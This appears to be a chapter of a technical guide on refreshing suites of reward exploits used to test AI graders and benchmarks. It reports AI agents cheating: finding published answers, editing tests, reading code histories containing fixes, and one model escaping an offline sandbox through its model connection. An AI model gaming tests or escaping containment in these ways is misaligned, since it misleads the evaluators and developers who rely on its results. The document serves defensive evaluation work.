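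If the suite influenced the grader, a pass means more on entries that nobody used for training, repair or selection. Those entries should preferably come from a different source, since new examples from the old source may share its gaps. Omni-Judge's perfect score on strings from one family of models did not predict its performance on strings from others. The team should also choose one grader before scoring it on the unused entries, because using those scores to choose between several graders would inflate the winner's score again.

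A pass also means little without the positive and honest controls. In the Omni-Judge experiment, training on five strings cut the success rate of unfamiliar strings to 1.3%, the best result on that measure, but the judge then rejected 16.5% of correct answers.

Even when all these conditions hold, some faults show up only when a policy trains against the grader, as General-Verifier's did. A team that has the resources for a few trial training runs should therefore do them before relying on the grader, and use another method to check whether the rewarded answers are correct.

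## How should a suite be refreshed?

Trial training runs can reveal exploits that a suite lacks, but they are expensive. Engineers can often find new exploits more cheaply, starting with the records of past runs. They then have to decide when the suite needs new entries and who may see them.

### Reading transcripts

In late 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US standards institute NIST that evaluates AI models, used language models to search the logs of its past evaluations for cheating. People checked every case of successful cheating that it reported. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, GPT-5 found a published answer online in three cases and o3 in one. On 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini passed the tests for five without writing a general fix, and o3 twice read a later version of the code that contained the fix. In CVE-Bench, agents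 must attack a server through one specified flaw, but several models produced the required effect without using it.

These counts are small, and CAISI warns that its search may have missed cases. Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. All 14 models examined tried to guess the answers to Cybench challenges, for example, and none succeeded. Some models edited the tests in SWE-bench Verified, which had no effect because the grader restores the tests before running them.

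Failed attempts like these are worth storing because they show what models try. An edit to the tests fails against a grader that restores the original tests, but may succeed against one that doesn't.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with "overzealous" reviewers, which are models told to flag anything suspicious, such as every internet search. People can then discard the false alarms. Several models read each transcript, and their disagreements revealed which instructions were unclear. The reviewers became more reliable when they could see the intended solution and examples of what counted as cheating and what didn't. CAISI also stores people's verdicts and reuses them to check the reviewers, which amounts to a regression suite for the reviewing process.

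### Looking for unusual behaviour

A reviewer that works from a list of known tricks may miss a new one. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) showed Claude Opus 4.6 an agent searching a project's stored history, where the agent could find the official fix. The model classified this as routine and identified the problem only after the researchers gave it a report describing the loophole.

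Their tool, also called Hodoscope, instead looks for behaviour that is more common in one group of runs than in others. The groups can be different models on one benchmark, or one model on different benchmarks. The tool splits each run into actions, has a language model summarise each action without the details of the task, and places the summaries on a map where similar actions are close together. At each point p on the map, it calculates:

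difference(p) = density of this group's actions − average density of the other groups' actions

A person then looks at actions from the places where the difference is large and decides whether anything is wrong.

On Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite deleted code, the model MiniMax-M2.5 consulted the project's history, which still contained the original code, notably more than other models did. After the maintainers removed that history, its score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12.5 percentage points each. The scores are all consistent with a test of 16 tasks, so those four models probably lost two tasks each, and chance could explain some of that. MiniMax-M2.5's larger fall is stronger evidence that access to the history had raised scores, especially as its running time nearly quadrupled once it had to write the code itself.

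The researchers measured how much reviewing the tool saves by counting the actions a person would have to read before reaching a clear exploit. The averages on three datasets were 1, 4 and 3 actions in the tool's order, compared with 6, 91 and 29 in random order. Two of the three datasets contained exploits that were already known. Leaving out the comparison between groups made little difference on two of the three datasets, so much of the benefit may come from sorting similar actions together. An exploit that every group uses equally often won't stand out, so it helps to include an older model or a benchmark that lacks the weakness.

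### Tasks that nobody can solve honestly

If a task is impossible, any pass is an exploit, so nobody has to judge whether the solution was legitimate. Prime Intellect's *Uncovering a universal offline sandbox escape* (August 2026) describes an exploit found this way. The company, which makes software for training and testing agents, had hidden a code word, removed it from the environment and cut off internet access. It expected every model to fail, but one run of GPT-5.6 Sol Pro submitted the right word. The agent had reached the web through the connection to the model itself, which must stay open even in an offline environment.

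A team could add a few impossible tasks to its ordinary tests for the same purpose. These tasks would reveal tampering and leaked answers, but not a grader that accepts nearly correct work. The team should keep them out of training, because only exploits would earn reward on them.

### Attacks and checks around training

Most of the exploits in the studies described so far came from repeated automated attacks, and some developers now run such attacks before training. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers a run in which a model made more than 100 million attempts over four weeks. Before the run, the developers gave an attacking agent a full taxonomy of known exploits, had it try to beat the command-line tasks, and dropped every task it beat.

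Checks continued during training, with a judge looking for signs of an exploit in software and command-line submissions that passed their tests. A flagged submission received the same reward as a failed attempt of equal length. The developers updated the judge's instructions as the model discovered new exploits and removed tasks where new exploits had appeared.

Removing an exploitable task protects the training run but throws away good material for a suite, so a team should first store the task, the exploit and the grader that accepted it. Changing the judge during a run means that exploit rates from different weeks are no longer comparable. Running the latest judge on a sample of old submissions would fix this.

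New checks can also find exploits in old data. After confirming 12 wrong patches on the DeepSWE benchmark's leaderboard, Rajan ran the new tests for the eight affected tasks on all 437 of their passing patches. The tests rejected 31, including 19 that no reviewer had examined. Those 19 are only candidates until somebody checks them, but finding them cost almost nothing. Searching training data can also be cheap. Rajan's check of 384 rewarded runs from NVIDIA cost $2.51.

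### When to refresh

None of the studies discussed so far compares refresh schedules, such as monthly updates against updates only when a new model appears. The evidence for any particular schedule is therefore indirect, and it favours updating in response to events over updating on a fixed calendar.

The clearest reason to refresh a suite is the arrival of a stronger attacking model. Luo and colleagues looked for exploits in runs that had passed tasks in the unrepaired version of SWE-bench Pro. The table gives the share of passed tasks in which they confirmed at least one exploit.

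| Developer | Older model | Later model | Newest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 24% (Opus 4.7) | 73% (Fable 5) | 11% (Fable 5.1) |
| OpenAI | 2% (GPT-5.1) | 68% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 0% (GPT-6 Astra) |

The later of the two older OpenAI models produced exploits for 70 tasks where the earlier one produced none, and the reverse was true of one task. Later models were evidently exploiting weaknesses that earlier ones had not.

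The newest models reversed the trend. Differences in which tasks they passed explain little of this, since Fable 5 had used exploits on 67% of the tasks that Fable 5.1 also passed. But Luo and colleagues did not hold access to the internet or to project histories constant, so the reversal may reflect a change in the models or in their opportunities to cheat. In either case, a team that refreshed its suite only when it saw more cheating would have seen no reason to act when GPT-6 Astra appeared. It would do better to tell each new model to attack the tasks and record which ones it can exploit. When Rajan did this, a stronger attacker raised the exploitable share of the same tasks from 22.4% to 57.8%.

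A change in the grader's design is another reason to refresh a suite. Reflection AI at first ran the graders for its synthetic command-line tasks in the same environment as the agent, then separated them because the shared design was not robust. Such a change can make many old exploits obsolete, so the team needs entries that attack whatever still passes from the agent to the grader.

A team should also refresh the suite if new attacks succeed while every stored one fails, as happened in the later rounds of the KernelBench loop. A single confirmed exploit justifies a new entry. If it belongs to a new class, it also justifies a new search, because the grader may have related weaknesses.

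A regular schedule is useful for checking that old entries still work. Buchanan and colleagues found that 12 of the 28 tasks they repaired in Terminal-Bench 2.0 had broken since release because outside software, websites or other services had changed. Stored exploits can break for the same reasons. Cheaper language models agreed poorly about which tasks had broken this way, so the researchers relied on running the reference solutions. A suite's maintainers could run the honest controls and the deliberately vulnerable graders every week or month, even when the main grader hasn't changed.

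### What to keep and what to retire

Replaying old entries takes so little compute that there is rarely a reason to delete them, but the headline score should exclude them once every recent grader passes them. Suppose a grader passes 300 old entries and fails 10 of 20 new ones. Its overall score is 97%, which hides that it fails half of the new entries. A more informative report would use the score on new entries as the main score and list any old exploit that has started working again.

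Dan and colleagues do something similar with the repaired SWE-bench Pro. Leading systems solve nearly all of its 642 tasks, so the full set no longer separates them, but the researchers suggest keeping it as a regression test for agent products. If a product fails a task that every recent system solves, its developers should investigate. On a separate Hard split of 51 tasks, the researchers report scores from 52.9% to 98.0%, compared with 87.2% to 99.4% on the full set.

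A hard set of reward exploits would be useful too, but the way it is chosen can distort comparisons between graders. Dan and colleagues considered tasks that at least two of five model families had failed. If a team chooses exploits because certain graders accepted them, those graders will look worse than graders that weren't used to choose the set. The team should therefore use one group of graders to choose the hard set and then use the set to compare a different group.

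Some entries should be removed. An entry is harmful if its exploit turns out to be a correct solution, and useless if the deliberately vulnerable grader rejects it and nobody can repair it. Near-copies can move to an archive, with one or two from each group kept in the regular suite.

### Open entries, sealed entries and fresh attacks

Since entries that guide repairs can't also measure them fairly, a sensible arrangement has three parts:

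- Open entries, which the people and programs repairing the grader can study and rerun after every change.
- A sealed set, which they never see and which the team scores only rarely.
- A budget for fresh attacks on the current grader, some by a model that can read its code and some by a model that can't.

The sealed set should hold out whole exploit classes. If each class has five entries and the team seals each entry with a one-in-five chance, 99.8% of the sealed entries will have at least one other entry from the same class in the open set. A repair fitted to those open entries could then score well on the sealed set without blocking any unfamiliar class. The fresh attacks should come in several rounds with repairs between them, since repeated search protected the Terminal Bench graders better than one repair based on a fixed collection of attacks.

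If the exploits in a sealed class work on a grader already in use, the team is hiding a known weakness from the people who could fix it. The best solution is probably to treat sealed classes as consumable. The team repairs the grader using the open entries, scores it once on the sealed set, and then opens any sealed class whose exploits still work, so that engineers can fix the weakness before anyone relies on the grader. The team will need a steady supply of new classes to replace the ones it opens.

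### One refresh cycle

Suppose a team has 240 exploits in 24 classes, 18 open and six sealed. Its current grader rejects all 180 entries in the open classes. When a stronger model appears, the team uses it to make 400 new attacks.

| Attacker | Attacks | Earned reward | Honest solutions | Exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot read the grader's code | 300 | 39 | 24 | 15 (5%) |
| Can read the grader's code | 100 | 37 | 7 | 30 (30%) |

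Comparing the 76 rewarded submissions with reference solutions settles 60 of them automatically. People review the other 16, which takes 32 hours at two hours each. (This is roughly the rate at which engineers reviewed flagged tasks in SWE-bench Pro.)

Of the 45 exploits, 31 belong to open classes, four to a sealed class, and ten to four new classes. Removing near-copies leaves 24 new entries: 14 in the open classes, three in the sealed class, and seven in the new classes. The team draws lots to decide which new classes to seal. Two of them, with four entries between them, become open, and the other two, with three entries between them, join the sealed set. The people who sorted the exploits have now seen the sealed ones, so they can't work on the repair.

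| Stage | Open entries | Sealed entries |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 180 in 18 classes | 60 in 6 classes |
| After adding the new exploits | 198 in 20 classes | 66 in 8 classes |
| After opening the sealed classes that still work | 218 in 23 classes | 46 in 5 classes |

A fixer uses the open entries to repair the grader until it rejects all 198. The repaired grader still accepts 118 of 120 honest controls. The team then scores it on the sealed set, where it accepts nine of the 66 exploits. Those nine come from three of the eight classes, so the repair does not extend to every unfamiliar class.

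The team opens those three classes, which contain 20 entries, and the fixer repairs the grader again. Because this repair may introduce new weaknesses, the team has saved 200 attacks for the final version. Three of the 150 attacks without the code succeed (2%), as do four of the 50 with it (8%). If the attacks are independent, the fall from 30% to 8% is unlikely to be chance, but the fall from 5% to 2% easily could be.

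The team should report the sealed result, the final attack rates and the name of the attacking model, and use the open score only internally. The grader already blocks the five classes that remain sealed, so testing its next repair on them can show little except whether an old weakness has returned. The team needs new sealed classes before the next cycle, preferably from a different attacking model or another organisation.

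### What maintaining a benchmark costs

The best public figures on labour come from SWE-bench Pro. Dan and colleagues repaired 391 of its 731 tasks and retired 89. They report that 23 engineers spent 404 hours deciding whether the problems flagged in 200 of the tasks were real, or about two hours per task. Much of the work happened at other stages, such as a final review that edited 340 further tasks, so dividing the 404 hours by all 480 changed tasks would understate the labour per task.

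The engineers rejected the flags on 45 of the 200 tasks, so a team that accepted every automated flag would have made many needless changes. The researchers also gave each corrected instruction to an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, and kept the correction only if that engineer's solution passed the hidden tests. Maintainers of a suite could use the same check for its honest controls, since a person who hasn't seen the stored solutions may solve the task in a way that a repaired grader wrongly rejects.

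Terminal-Bench 2.0 went through human review, AI review and trial attacks before its release, but within months users had more than 50 fault reports open. To produce version 2.1, Buchanan and colleagues used one agent to collect evidence about each task, another to diagnose faults and propose repairs, and a third to challenge the diagnosis and run the reference solution. Maintainers made the final decisions on the proposed changes.

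This workflow flagged 71% of the tasks that the maintainers eventually repaired, and 57% of its flags were on those tasks. These figures are not an independent test, because the maintainers used the workflow to help decide what needed repair. On 34 tasks from another collection, people confirmed 12 of the workflow's 14 flags. They also found that it had missed two bugs in shared grading code, which affected 13 tasks.

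Neither project was mainly about exploits, and both left graders that could pass wrong solutions. Rajan could still exploit nearly a quarter of the tasks sampled from the repaired SWE-bench Pro, and reports that Terminal-Bench 2.1 fixed none of the four wrong passes found on the previous version's leaderboard. Reviewing instructions and reference solutions is valuable, but a team that wants graders to resist exploits also has to put some of its effort into attacking the graders.

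### Comparing results across versions

Changing a test makes old and new scores harder to compare. Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on both versions of Terminal-Bench and found that the overall ranking barely changed. Its rank correlation was 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order. Individual scores moved by up to 12 percentage points, however, and some agents moved by up to three places. The average relationship was:

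score on version 2.1 = 2.1 + 1.04 × score on version 2.0

An agent that scored 60% on the old version should therefore score about 64.5% on the new one. This conversion isn't reliable enough for close comparisons, because Claude Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code scored more than seven points above its predicted score. Five tasks whose graders had rejected valid work accounted for about 63% of the total change in pass rates on the repaired tasks.

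Replaying a suite of frozen exploits takes much less compute than running 19 agents again, so a team that keeps its old graders working can score all of them on every new version instead of converting old scores. The team should number each version, record what changed and publish the result for each open entry, so that others can recalculate scores on the entries that two versions share. Buchanan and colleagues recommend numbered releases with a public record of changes, and Dan and colleagues advise maintainers to release every grade.

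Fresh attack rates are harder to compare, because both the attacker and the grader change. Running the previous attacking model alongside the new one for one cycle would show how much of a change in the rate comes from the attacker. Independent repairs also make scores harder to compare. Dan and colleagues mention another team's corrected version of SWE-bench Pro, which refined 102 tasks, so a score on "SWE-bench Pro" now means little without the version.

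### Should exploits be public?

Several groups, including the evaluators METR and Scale AI and ordinary users of SWE-bench Verified, discovered the loopholes that CAISI's *Background* describes. Prime Intellect says that knowledge of common exploits currently comes from people who happen to see agents use them, and it calls for "a broad exchange within the community". Reward exploits seem to have no central registry like the CVE list in software security. Collections such as Terminal Wrench and Djinn help, but they are research datasets, and evaluators wouldn't expect to report or look up new exploits there.

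Prime Intellect's discovery shows why a registry would be useful. The weakness came from a common way of building offline environments, so it affected more than one company's software. Prime Intellect fixed its framework, and Meridian Labs made similar fixes to Inspect, another widely used framework. Before publishing, Prime Intellect also warned several evaluation organisations, including METR and the UK AI Security Institute. The repaired SWE-bench Pro's environment also leaves only the connection to the model open, so its maintainers would have had good reason to replay the exploit.

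Open records can also help people measure the damage from an exploit. CAISI points out that SWE-bench publishes the logs of leaderboard submissions, so users could check how a newly discovered loophole had affected past results. Dan and colleagues say they describe exploits because benchmark operators need the information to defend themselves, and they publish countermeasures with the benchmark. Rajan proposed repairs to DeepSWE's maintainers for nine exploitable tasks, each with a test that rejects the exploit.

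The objection is that policies and attackers can read the same material, and experiments by Hu and colleagues show that policies can learn from it. CAISI raises a related concern about solution write-ups and suggests that developers share them only on request or make them harder to collect automatically.

Publishing a description of an exploit while keeping the working code private offers only partial protection, because a capable model can often rebuild the exploit from the description. Models did so in about half of the hinted attacks on the original Terminal Bench graders. But keeping everything private would leave other teams training and testing models with graders that have a known weakness.

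When an exploit is published may matter more than whether it is kept secret. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan reported the loophole in Commit0 to its maintainers, who fixed it and reevaluated the models. If whoever finds an exploit first tells the affected maintainers and gives them time to fix it, the delay does other teams little harm and denies attackers an easy target. The public record can then include the exploit class, the affected and repaired software versions, and a test for the weakness. A registry could give the working exploit on request to people who build graders.

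A shared library can't replace a team's sealed set, however strictly the registry controls access. Once a class is in the library, anyone repairing a grader may have studied it, so a team that contributes a sealed class has to find another to take its place.
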